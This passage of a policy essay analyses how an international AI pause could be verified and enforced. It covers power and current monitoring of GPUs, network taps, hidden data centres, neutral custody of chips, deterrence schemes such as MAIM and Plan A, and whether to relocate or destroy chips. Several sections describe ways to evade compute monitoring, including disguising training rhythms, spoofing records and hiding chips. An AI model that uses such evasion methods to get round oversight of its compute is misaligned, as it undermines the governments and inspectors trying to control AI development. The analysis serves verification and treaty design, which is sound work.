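Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only an extreme form of one worked well, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small experiments, this disguise required 93 to 267% more computing power to train an equally good model. At the 100-megawatt site, that would stretch a 22-day run to between six and twelve weeks, with the meter recording every day. But they had no measurements from a real cluster. The method also detects any similar rhythm, so work other than training could set it off.

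A newer test used real hardware, though only a single H200 and a very small model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the chip's power cable and recorded the current during permitted work. A program then flagged any readings that differed, so it didn't need examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 50,000 chips would have nearly 6,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting.

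The method also depends on a recording that includes all the permitted work and nothing else. If the recording leaves something out, the monitor raises constant alarms, so the fault is obvious. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors record, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some training themselves, but Kimpson found that this doesn't reveal every such fault. Custody reduces this problem because the custodian runs the chips and the owner has no chance to spoil the recording. The rival parties would still have to watch the custodian's staff.

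A network tap records the data that passes along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap for all the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre. Inspectors receive only short codes computed from the data, so they can check the traffic against declarations without reading it. The tap doesn't directly stop secret training, but it makes it harder to get the finished model out of the building. The traffic between chips would reveal more, but according to Baker and colleagues, capturing all of it would mean redesigning the networking hardware next to the chips.

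All these measurements have some margin of error, and Baker and colleagues expect them to work best where a small amount of undeclared computing is not a major concern. Here it would be a major concern, because a run of 10^26 operations could use as few as 7,900 H100-equivalents. That many chips would stand out in an idle warehouse, but they would be only 6% of the load at a running 100-megawatt site. If someone could combine a few chips from every site in the world, the 7,900 would be only 0.04% of the world total.

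The custodian could avoid much of this difficulty by limiting the traffic between chips, which hampers training far more than inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside it. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need about 62 years for a run of 10^26 operations. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any software, so verifying the limit would be nearly as simple as checking that the chips were off. The custodian would have to tighten the limit if researchers found ways to train over slower links.

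The table shows which methods could work on chips that already exist.

| Method | Pre-pause chips | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and counting | Yes | Available now |
| Cameras | Yes | Available now, but remote video needs protection against fakes |
| Limits on links between groups | Yes | Small changes to existing equipment, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Location by signal delay | Those with a built-in key, after a firmware update | Rudimentary version working on H100s |
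| Power sensors | Yes | One test on a single chip, and simulations |
| Reruns of declared work | Yes | Needs a trusted cluster and better defences against fabricated records |
| Network taps | Partly | Full coverage needs redesigned networking hardware |
| Separate security processor beside each chip | Perhaps | Under two years to design and test, by a 2024 estimate |
| Security built into the chip | Existing features are probably too weak | Might mean replacing millions of chips |

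A pause that stopped production would probably rule out the last method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready for use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. A custodian has an advantage because its guards and the parties' observers are on site all the time.

It is easy to show that stored chips are idle, but harder to show that they are still there and genuine. A running chip can sign messages, answer location checks and produce a fingerprint every hour, so the custodian would soon notice if someone had taken it. A chip in a crate can do none of this, so the custodian would have to rely on guards, cameras and seals, and regularly open a few randomly chosen crates to switch on the chips inside.

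### Chips in orbit

A satellite is easy to track, but nobody can open it once it is in orbit. The launch site would therefore be the last place to catch an owner who had passed off fakes as chips and kept the real ones on the ground. Inspectors would need to test a much larger sample before launch than they would for a warehouse they could visit again.

Undersea containers are not quite as bad. Nobody can open them in place either, but a ship can raise one for inspection.

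If the chips in orbit are switched off, their containers should have no large solar panels. Telescopes or other satellites could probably confirm this without any signal from the containers, because running 7,900 H100-equivalents would take about 63,000 square metres of panel, the area of nine football pitches.

Satellites that run their chips would need large panels and plenty of power whether they were training a model or serving customers, so inspectors would depend on sensors installed before launch. If a sensor failed, nobody could replace it, and the parties would have to decide whether to trust the satellite without it or switch the satellite off. Running chips could produce fingerprints in orbit as evidence that they were genuine, but a switched-off chip would provide no such evidence, possibly for the rest of its life.

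### Chips that nobody declared

None of these checks covers a chip that its owner never declared. Until the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the nuclear sites that governments declared, and it missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. It now considers everything it can learn about a country's nuclear activities.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how data centres become harder to recognise as they get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. At 1,000, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records also become less useful for finding smaller sites. There may be only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in the world, but perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, along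 with millions of ordinary businesses that use similar amounts of electricity.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, but that figure comes from one small open study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners in the study weren't trying to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although larger sites in that range would be difficult to conceal.

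Researchers working from public sources have located only a minority of the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15% of the 20.2 million, compared with about 27% in the July 2026 count mentioned earlier. Epoch looks only for very large sites that it can confirm from public sources, so governments with inspectors and access to company records should find many more. They would still have to find most of the stock through declarations and sales records rather than satellite images.

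Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) think a state would find it easier to hide AI chips underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building than under the sea. Their paper, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considers a secret undersea site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Once the site was running, satellites would probably not detect its heat, and microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up its sound. But building it would require shipyards that can make pressure vessels and some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, which satellites can track. Large training runs also break down often, so repair ships would have to keep returning.

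Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because an owner can spread training over many small sites. Tracking works well for new chips, and if nobody can acquire more, inspectors have to find the hidden ones only once. But tracking chips made before the pause means reconstructing years of sales.

People may be the best source of evidence about the rest. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Someone in a group that size might talk, especially if the agreement offered rewards and protection. But a secret project could select its staff more carefully, and would need fewer people as AI took over more of the research. National intelligence agencies would also look for hidden sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from such agencies, and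 a neutral custodian would probably depend on American and Chinese agencies to watch each other's countries.

Whether these checks are enough depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs. Finishing a run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations in a year would take about 119,000 H100-equivalents, more than Koopmanschap and Barten think might escape detection at a single site. A run of 10^26 would take only 7,900, too few for satellites to find reliably even when nobody is hiding the site.

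## Would custody hold if one side broke the pause?

Suppose the United States and China have both handed over the chips they declared, and a custodian keeps them switched off in warehouses in several neutral countries. Two years later, an American intelligence agency reports that China seems to be running a hidden site with 101,000 H100-equivalents (the roles could just as easily be reversed). If training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations, the site needs 29 days to train one, and the agency doesn't know when the site started.

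### From suspicion to response

The agency's evidence might be unexplained electricity use, purchases of cooling equipment and the word of one informant. Suppose the US government had previously thought there was a one-in-ten chance that China was cheating. Suppose also that evidence like this turns up 90% of the time when a state is cheating and 5% of the time when it isn't. The chance that China is cheating is now

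(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67%

The inputs are invented, but they show how a good intelligence report can still leave a one-in-three chance that the accusation is false.

China says the site is a telephone exchange and offers a visit in a month. Arms control disputes often take much longer. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, and the two were still arguing when the treaty ended in 2019. In a month, China could finish the training run, copy the model onto a portable drive and start moving the chips. A panel that rules on violations would therefore have to decide within days.

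An outside critic of the AI Futures Project's plan compares detecting a violation of the pause with detecting a nuclear attack. American and Russian radar can both detect a missile launch, and each government knows that the other can. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a panel of experts, who are known for disagreeing, concluding that a violation had probably happened. The critic expects leaders to have less faith in a threat of retaliation that depends on such a panel.

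The custodian has an easier decision than the panel, because the chips stay off whichever side is right. A 67% chance of cheating is a good reason to keep the chips locked up, even though it is a poor basis for bombing a building. The strongest pressure on the custodian would probably come from Washington, which would have kept its promises and would want its chips back. The custodian can refuse if the agreement compensates compliant parties without returning their chips, but it would be refusing a great power that believes it is losing a race.

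Either government might then try to take the chips by force. The United States would want to catch up, and China, once exposed, would have less to lose. One large cargo aircraft could carry off about 13,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about seven months for a training run of 10^26 operations. To do the run in 22 days, the raiders would have to take everything from a 100-megawatt site, which would fill about ten aircraft. Reinstalling it would then take perhaps four months, giving other governments time to respond.

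The custodian's staff would have to carry out their standing orders and destroy the chips before their defences failed, perhaps within a few hours. Destroying a site because of a false alarm would ruin equipment that cost nearly $3 billion new, a serious loss but less than 1% of the stock that existed at the end of 2025. If the chips were spread across many sites, staff could act on weaker evidence than if they were all in one place.

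None of this stops the hidden site. Governments would have to do that themselves, and the gentler methods are slow. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade if China won't agree to slow AI development. The same threat could help enforce an agreement, but trade restrictions rarely change a government's policy within 29 days.

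China might instead leave the pause openly. Under *Article XV* of a draft treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a withdrawing state must either permanently disable its chip clusters and chip-making equipment or move them off its territory, to a place under control that the treaty's agency approves. The other parties can still take protective action against the state if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. This clause comes closer to relocation than anything in the plans discussed earlier. Its weakness is timing, since a state would have to give up its chips just after deciding to use them, whereas under neutral custody they would have left years before.

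### Deterrence by destruction

Two existing ideas rely on threats to destroy chips. The earlier one, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), needs no treaty. Its proponents expect that if a state bid aggressively to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They think such sabotage would be relatively easy, so states would expect it and hold back.

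In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, governments would build a regime of mutually assured compute destruction that humanity "intentionally enters". The new data centres' locations should make them quick to destroy with few weapons, whereas an attack under MAIM would hit a rival's home territory and might start a war.

Neutral custody is meant to deny everyone the chips without an attack. Under both of the other arrangements, the violator keeps its computing power until someone takes it away. A custodian already has the chips, so if everyone hesitates, the chips stay in custody. But this applies only to chips the custodian holds. To stop a hidden site or a restarted factory, the other parties would again have to rely on the threats used under MAIM.

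### Three challenges to Plan A

In July 2026 Tom Davidson of Forethought wrote that Plan A's threat would work only if the other side could detect a violation quickly and reliably, could destroy the violator's computing power quickly, and actually chose to do so.

Davidson emphasises speed because Plan A lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Davidson calculates from this that an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). Even if detection took only a few days, the violator might already have finished, or might have copied its models and algorithms somewhere safe before losing its data centres.

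A pause that stopped chip production would avoid most of this acceleration, because the stock of chips would not grow. Better algorithms could still speed up a later race. A reviewer on LessWrong, in *Plan A by AI 2040*, questions whether a faster explosion is necessarily more dangerous. The reviewer thinks the risk depends more on how well people understand AI alignment when the explosion starts, and that this understanding would improve during the delay. That is a fair point about the long-term risk, but it doesn't help a government that has to respond to a violation within days.

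The second challenge is destroying the chips quickly. A violator could prepare to disrupt the other side's military operations and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own foreign data centres, and from anywhere near the host country. A neutral custodian would want the same ban for both sides. The LessWrong reviewer also wonders how reliable Plan A's self-destruct provisions would be, and the same doubt applies to a custodian's standing orders.

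Davidson worries most about the third challenge. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps the United States from attacking Russia, which is the act everyone wants to prevent. Under Plan A, if the United States cheats, China can destroy the American data centres, but the United States will then destroy China's, so fear of retaliation discourages China from enforcing the deal.

The contrast is slightly overstated, because nuclear retaliation is also irrational after the event. It can't bring back the destroyed cities, yet governments have spent decades trying to convince one another that they would retaliate anyway. But a country that has suffered a nuclear strike has already lost most of what it might have saved by holding back. When China discovers the American violation, its data centres are still running and its economy depends on them, so it has more to lose by retaliating.

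By the 2030s that dependence could be extreme. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the plan for 80,000 Hours, write that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the middle of the decade. In the scenario, the government pays everyone a dividend whose value, Astral Codex Ten explains, is tied to computing power. Davidson argues that destroying data centres would not be enough, because the violator could rebuild them with its chip factories and robots. Those would have to be destroyed too, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy. As an early sign of how companies might resist such measures, Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls on its chips.

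One possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove human hesitation, but also the last chance to catch a mistake. With evidence like that in the example above, one attack in three would hit an innocent party.

The AI Futures Project has responded to some of these concerns. In its reply to the critic who wanted clear procedures for disputes, it says its members debated how much structure to impose and decided to leave most decisions to governments, case by case. It argues that open research combined with the threat of destruction would still be much better than the present situation, and it invites anyone with a better design to propose one. It proposes to address the danger of a failed deal by putting the data centres where their owner can't defend them.

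That makes destruction more likely once a rival's troops are moving, but someone still has to order them to move. Davidson's alternative, limiting chips while software improves, would be easier to reverse, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy ones they had already built. Davidson says the AI Futures Project isn't sure which approach is safer either.

The table shows how the three challenges change when the chips are old, idle and in neutral hands.

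| Challenge | Plan A | Idle pre-pause chips in neutral custody |
|---|---|---|
| Fast detection | Inspectors may have only days | Guards would notice an armed seizure at once, but a hidden site is as hard to find as ever |
| Fast destruction | All the violator's new data centres, factories and robots | One site at a time, when the custodian is about to lose it |
| Willingness to act | The injured side must risk its own data centres | Nobody has to act to keep the chips off, but someone must be willing to attack a hidden site |

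Custody helps most with the third challenge. Owners will already have lost the income from their idle chips, and the economy will have adjusted to doing without them, so refusing to release them would do little further harm. But if the custodian runs the chips for customers, much of Davidson's problem returns, because stopping the chips would also cut off users in the key holders' own countries.

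### How likely is a breakdown?

Two members of the AI Futures Project have given personal estimates of these risks. One thinks an international slowdown has a roughly 50% chance of collapsing or seriously deteriorating within its first ten years. The other thinks there is around a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other parties to act.

The few precedents lasted for very different lengths of time. Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted for decades until Russia suspended the last one in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the 2015 Iran deal, which lasted barely two years. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports the plan's conclusion from this: if the race is going to start again anyway, it is better for that to happen early and in good conditions than late and in chaos.

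If the risk stays constant, a 50% chance of failure over ten years is about 6.7% a year, and the chance rises to 75% within 20 years and 88% within 30. The halt proposed in the draft treaty discussed earlier might last decades, so a pause of that kind needs a plan for failure.

The 20% figure rests partly on the estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power, and partly on doubt about whether either government would try. It also depends on features of Plan A that a pause might not share. Plan A includes publishing AI research, and the same member estimates that covert projects could use about 38% of the resulting progress. Under the strictest alternative considered, which keeps researchers and auditors isolated for long periods, the share would be about 7%. A pause that restricted research would leave a covert project with less research to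 use. The risks of breakdown and of a successful covert project aren't directly comparable, but the member thinks breakdown is the bigger risk overall, even though a covert project's success would be slightly worse.

Support for a pause could be weak from the start. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, though the two presidents may have an opening to cooperate on the most dangerous risks. Davidson points out that presidents change and that public support for a pause may fade.

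Custody would probably do little to prevent a breakdown, but it could make one less dangerous, because a government that quit would leave its declared chips behind. This works only if enough other governments still want the pause, since the custodian's authority comes from the agreement. If the United States and China both quit and demanded their chips, a small host state would have little reason to resist. A gradual decline might be just as damaging. Members could stop paying the guards or withdraw their observers over an unrelated quarrel, making the warehouses easier to rob while the treaty was still formally in force.

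### What strikes on data centres would achieve

If a state refused to stop, its rivals could attack its data centres. One modelling study estimates how long such attacks would delay the United States or China on the way to superintelligence. It starts from a forecast of the world's computing power and puts China's share at about 9% by the time of the strikes. It then models how computing power speeds up software progress and calculates how much later each country would reach a given level of AI with some of the chips removed.

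| Attack | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90% of a country's existing computing power | Very little delay, because new chips soon replace the old ones |
| Chip factories and packaging plants alone | Nearly ten times the peak delay, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both together | Little increase in the peak delay, but the attack stays effective for longer |
| Both, then 90% of new computing power every month | The longest delay |

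The study's overall estimate is that an attack would delay superintelligence by one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by no more than three years in any scenario. Attackers would have to hit several dozen targets in a nuclear-armed country, and the study describes a pre-emptive Chinese strike on the United States as almost infeasible.

The defender can also recover some of the lost time by taking over the chips that survive. In the model, the government gives 90% of them to its leading laboratory, which uses them all for research. This nearly cancels out the effect of the combined attack on data centres and factories. After a weaker attack, the laboratory could end up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack, so a blockade of Taiwan, for example, might speed up the American project.

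These results assume that the defender keeps racing and building data centres on the original schedule. The study notes that private investors would probably be more cautious about funding data centres after a bombing. Its figures also depend on a very uncertain forecast of software progress. It covers only the destruction of computing power, not attacks on people or other parts of an AI project.

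The study is about countries in a race, but it suggests why custody might be more effective than bombing. Strikes fail mainly because new chips keep arriving. A pause that closed the factories and removed the existing chips would resemble the last row of the table, without any bombing. The effect would last only as long as the factories stayed closed, and it would not undo algorithms already discovered. A government that broke the pause could also seize every permitted chip in the country for its leading laboratory, as the defender does in the model. The permitted stock therefore has to be safe even if one government controls all of it, however many companies own it beforehand.

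An attacker would also face a timing problem, because strikes on factories work best early, when there is little evidence that AI has become dangerous enough to justify them. Removing chips also works best early, but governments could probably agree to it on much weaker evidence than they would need to start a war.

### Unequal losses and the temptation to go first

China would lose a larger proportion of its computing power than the United States if Plan A's threat were carried out. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. After mutual destruction, each side would rely on its cold storage, where the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. China would drop from more than half of America's computing power to a tenth, so it would have a strong reason not to enforce the deal.

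The critic mentioned earlier can imagine the opposite, where China triggers the destruction to weaken America, without any AI danger, because its own economy depends less on AI chips. Beijing might fear that an unstable American president would do the same. Idle chips are much less useful for this kind of attack because destroying them would not shut down anything people were using.

Under custody, the United States would give up far more than China at the handover. Friedman argues that Washington would not accept a deal that let China catch up, while Beijing would see one that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Salib also thinks China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Custody would narrow the gap in chips, which suits China and makes the United States more likely than China to regret the arrangement.

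China would gain more than the United States from seizing all the chips. With about 10% of the world's AI computing power, China would end up with ten times what it had before the pause. By the rule Davidson uses, that would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The United States, with 72%, would have only 1.4 times as much as before, which would make one about a quarter faster. An American government would therefore have good reason to object to any site that China could reach more easily than the United States could.

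A government might attack out of greed or out of fear that its rival will attack first. Let V be the value of the chips to a government that captures them, s the chance that its attempt succeeds, L the harm it would suffer if its rival got them, q the chance of that happening if it waits, and C the cost of attacking, including the risk of war. If going first removes the rival's chance, attacking looks worthwhile when

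sV + qL > C

Suppose V is 50, L is 100 and C is 10, in arbitrary units. Suppose also that the attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding (s) and that the rival would otherwise have a 6% chance of getting the chips (q). Greed then contributes 5 and fear contributes 6. Neither exceeds C alone, but their total of 11 does, which is enough to justify an attack. If the custodian doubled its chance of destroying the chips before anyone could remove them, s and q might both fall by half, and the total would drop to 5.5. Better defences would make each government less tempted and less afraid, provided both believed in them. If only one did, the other might still attack.

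This calculation becomes harder with more than two powers. *To MAIM or not to MAIM* relays the criticism that, unlike the Cold War, AI deterrence would involve several competitors at once. Davidson imagines China and Europe secretly cooperating on an intelligence explosion that the United States couldn't stop, because it could reach only some of Europe's data centres. Under custody, China and Europe would have to seize the chips from a third party, which would be hard to keep secret. But more countries would be interested in seizing them. A regional power with almost no AI chips could become a serious competitor by capturing one 100-megawatt site. A nuclear power with no AI industry might also threaten to strike everyone's data centres to gain a say in what happened next.

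The temptation could grow during a long pause. The LessWrong reviewer cites the argument that a rising state can't guarantee how it will behave once it is stronger, so a declining rival may prefer to fight while it still can. A government that believed its rival was improving its algorithms faster, or had hidden more chips, would be in that position, because it would expect to do worse in a later race than in one that started now.

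The handover may be the most dangerous period. The custodian's guards and destruction systems would be new, and each government would still have some chips at home to add to any it captured. But if the two sides hand over their chips in matched batches, a government that becomes suspicious can hold back its next shipment while inspectors investigate, an option it would lose once its last batch had gone.

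## Is relocation better than leaving, disabling or destroying the chips?

A government that thought a handover too dangerous could instead keep its pre-pause chips running at home under inspection, switch them off where they are, remove the parts that training depends on, or destroy them. Koopmanschap and Barten list the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements. The lists include on-site inspectors, kill switches and limits on the links between chips, but not destroying chips or sending them abroad.

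The table compares the five options for an owner that leaves the pause openly. Most of the entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| | Running at home, monitored | Off at home | Links between groups removed | Stored abroad under custody | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added breakout time | About a week | Weeks | One to two months | Months, or years if the owner can't retake them | Years, if chip factories close too |
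| Reversibility | Immediate | Weeks | Weeks to months | Months | None |
| Main cost | Inspectors and equipment | Lost income | Refitting and inspectors | Lost income, shipping and guards | Lost income and the chips themselves |
| Lost inference | None | All | Little for most models | All | All |
| Verification | Hard | Easy | Fairly easy | Easy on site, harder in transit | Easy, but nobody can repeat it |
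| Political acceptability | Highest | Low | Fairly high | Very low | Very low |

Most of the cost comes from switching the chips off, wherever they are. An idle 100-megawatt site loses up to $2.4 billion a year, while crating and shipping its racks would probably cost tens of millions. A government willing to switch its chips off could therefore send them abroad for a few per cent more in the first year, plus the cost of guards and warehouses. The political difficulty would increase much more, because the government would have to trust a custodian and explain to voters why the chips had left the country. A government that distrusted every possible custodian might prefer to destroy the chips so that no rival could get them.

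### Keeping the chips at home

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a mild form of pause in which companies may use their computing power only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. The team thinks the US government could impose such limits on American companies now, with almost no preparation. But companies might stockpile training data, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Both would help a chip owner that later broke out of the pause.

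Friedman's more basic objection is that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but gives the state no reason to stay in the agreement as its leaders, its technology and the balance of power change.

Switching the chips off makes cheating much easier to detect. Scher and Thiergart explain that an operator could disconnect a whole data centre from main and backup power, and inspectors could confirm this from its electricity use or perhaps from thermal images. If the building also housed ordinary computers, the operator could unplug only the AI servers. It could even take the chips out of their racks and stack them on a table, where they couldn't run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires owners to switch chips off whenever inspectors can't be confident that the chips are doing only permitted work.

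None of this does much to slow an owner that expels the inspectors. Chips still in their racks might need only a couple of weeks of checks and repairs. Even reinstalling them can be quick. Nvidia says xAI began training in Memphis 19 days after the first rack arrived.

North Korea's nuclear reactor at Yongbyon shows the weakness of shutting equipment down but leaving it in the country under monitoring. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea shut the reactor down and stored about 8,000 used fuel rods at the site under international monitoring, to be sent abroad later. In December 2002 it broke the seals and expelled the inspectors. It restarted the reactor within about two months, and later in 2003 it said it had finished extracting plutonium from the rods. The monitoring revealed the breach at once, but North Korea still had access to the rods because they had never left the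 country.

### Removing essential parts

An owner could keep its chips at home and give up only the equipment that links them into large clusters. Companies could still serve most of their customers, because efficient inference needs no more than the low hundreds of closely connected chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. They think operators could limit the links this way within one to two years.

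Of the options that leave the chips at home, removing the switches and cables that connect them offers the best balance between safety and service. A custodian abroad could hold those parts while the owner keeps the chips. Whether that would slow a breakout depends on how quickly the owner could replace the missing parts.

The 43 racks that could finish a run of 10^26 operations in a year contain about 3,100 chips, and connecting them in a standard two-layer network would take only about 75 large switches with 128 ports each. A whole 100-megawatt site would need about 2,000. Large cloud companies own many thousands of switches for ordinary computing, and a government could order them to hand some over. Meta has trained a very large model over Ethernet, the type of network that ordinary data centres use. The owner could also hide spare switches before signing the agreement, and inspectors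 would struggle to find them because stored switches use no electricity.

The connections inside a rack would be harder to replace, because they are more specialised and ordinary data centres don't use them. But removing them would also slow inference for the largest models.

The chip's high-speed memory would be even harder to replace because only three companies make it, but it is built into the same package as the processor, so removing it would probably ruin the chip. Generally, the parts that are easiest to remove are also the easiest for an owner to replace. A split design would work much better if the processor boards went abroad and the racks, pumps and cables stayed at home. This would be a form of relocation that requires shipping less equipment, but the owner would also have less to rebuild if they got the boards back.

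### The case for destroying chips

The treaty commentary published alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that destroying existing chips would increase breakout time if algorithms did not improve, because a group that wanted to build superintelligence would first have to make its own chips. A companion essay, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, estimates that replicating the supply chain would take more than a decade, which is close to Scher and colleagues' figure.

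The commentary would still allow people to use the chips. It suggests that inspectors can track chips and check what they are doing, so a longer breakout time may not clearly justify shutting off every AI chip. Scher and colleagues add that access to chips gives countries a reason to join, since members could own and use them under supervision and non-members could not. They admit that their plan may not strike the best balance between safety and political viability. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that a halt should also preserve AI's benefits and be reversible once AI is safe. Destroying the chips would make both goals harder to meet.

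One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A makes a stronger case for destruction. The reader asks why governments with enough political will for such a deal shouldn't destroy a large share of the chips, along with the factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for building those machines. The reader would also disperse the engineers so that their shared knowledge was lost. Governments would then only have to watch for new factories, which the reader thinks would be much easier than controlling research.

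Destruction would also remove the need for a custodian, a host state or a rule about returning the chips, and it would reduce the compute overhang. Forethought warns that a large stock of restricted chips could make a rapid, software-driven intelligence explosion possible after a deal collapsed, if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented one. Chips in a foreign warehouse remain part of that stock as long as somebody might get them back.

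One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A, or better, but said hidden chips would be a problem. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little in a world full of data centres. But if other countries had destroyed their chips, and the project spent ten years making its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient, it might be only a few years from automating AI research. The same applies if the other chips were in custody and the custodian refused to release them. Unlike destroyed chips, those chips could still be released if the custodian changed its mind, although that would restart the race.

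The financial loss would be enormous. The chips that existed at the end of 2025 would have cost more than $400 billion to buy new, and many more have been bought since. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put worldwide spending on data centres in 2026 at almost $1 trillion, including about $670 billion by America's biggest technology companies.

Governments have sometimes agreed by treaty to destroy expensive equipment. Scher and colleagues note that the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and that the 1991 START treaty led Washington and Moscow to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. However, warships and warheads cost money to keep and, unlike AI chips, had no paying customers.

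Checking that the chips were destroyed would be fairly simple. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would watch the destruction and issue a certificate, and nobody could salvage or resell the parts without permission. An owner could still shred fakes and hide the real chips. Inspectors would have to find the fakes before they were shredded, whereas they could recheck chips stored in a warehouse years later.

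Destroying part of the stock would do little to slow a breakout. The chips on American soil could finish a run of 10^28 operations in about 20 days, and destroying half of them would raise that to about 40 days. To make the run take a year, the United States would have to destroy about 95% of them. Partial destruction makes more sense for chips that a custodian already holds, because the custodian would have fewer to guard and a thief would have less to gain. It could also help governments adjust the pause over time. *AI breakout time*, the September 2026 proposal for a margin of two to three years, recommends cutting the number of chips each party may hold if someone releases a model above the limit. A custodian could respond to such a release by destroying another batch.

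A slower alternative is to stop making chips and let the existing ones wear out while they serve customers. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a production moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips. They wrote this in 2025, when they thought the hardware needed for dangerous AI might not exist yet. The world's stock of chips has since grown several times larger, so if production stopped now, owners would still have enough chips for years to break the pause.

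### When relocation is worth the trouble

The next table estimates how long the United States would need for training runs of three sizes if it openly left a pause. It assumes that the government has 101,000 hidden chips, that factories stay closed and that methods don't improve. The assumed delays, which are rough guesses, are one week to switch running chips over to training, two weeks to restart idle ones, six weeks to replace missing links, and five months to seize chips abroad, ship them home and reinstall them. Each entry gives the time using either the declared chips or the hidden ones, whichever is faster.

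| Declared chips | 10^26 operations | 1.5 × 10^27 | 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running at home | 1 week | 10 days | 4 weeks |
| Off at home | 2 weeks | 17 days | 5 weeks |
| At home without links between groups | 29 days | 6 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Relocated, then retaken | 29 days | 5 months | 6 months |
| Relocated and out of reach, or destroyed | 29 days | 14 months | 7.8 years |

For the smallest run, relocation adds only about two weeks compared with switching the chips off at home, and no more than removing the links would, because the hidden chips set the limit. Governments would do better to spend their effort finding the hidden chips.

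For the larger runs, relocation makes a great difference if the owner can't retake the chips. Every option that leaves the chips at home gives other governments between ten days and nine weeks to respond, which is probably too little time to agree on sanctions, let alone for sanctions to work. Relocation would give them at least five months. If the custodian could be relied on to destroy the chips before losing them, relocation would give governments as much time as destroying the chips at the start, and they could still bring the chips back after a successful pause.

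If a dangerous run takes 1.5 × 10^27 operations, an owner can safely keep about 119,000 H100-equivalents at home, less than 1% of those now in the United States. Removing the links wouldn't raise that limit much, because the owner could replace them within weeks. Only relocation could keep more of today's AI services running than those chips can support and still leave a long breakout time, an advantage the table leaves out. The additional chips would have to run abroad under custody, which is the slowest and most expensive form of relocation, since most hosts would need two to four years to build the data centres.

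New chip production can make both relocation and destruction pointless. A state making 130,000 H100-equivalents a year, the low estimate for China, would take about three weeks to produce the 7,900 needed for a year-long run of 10^26 operations, and about 11 months to produce 119,000. The draft treaty would let the United States and China cap each year's production so that no country could build up enough capacity for a rapid breakout.

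Exemptions could have the same effect. The commentary published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want inspectors in their data centres, and it would allow less intrusive checks there. These organisations would be even less willing to send their chips abroad. An exemption for 119,000 military chips would use up that entire safe limit, however well the custodian guarded the rest.
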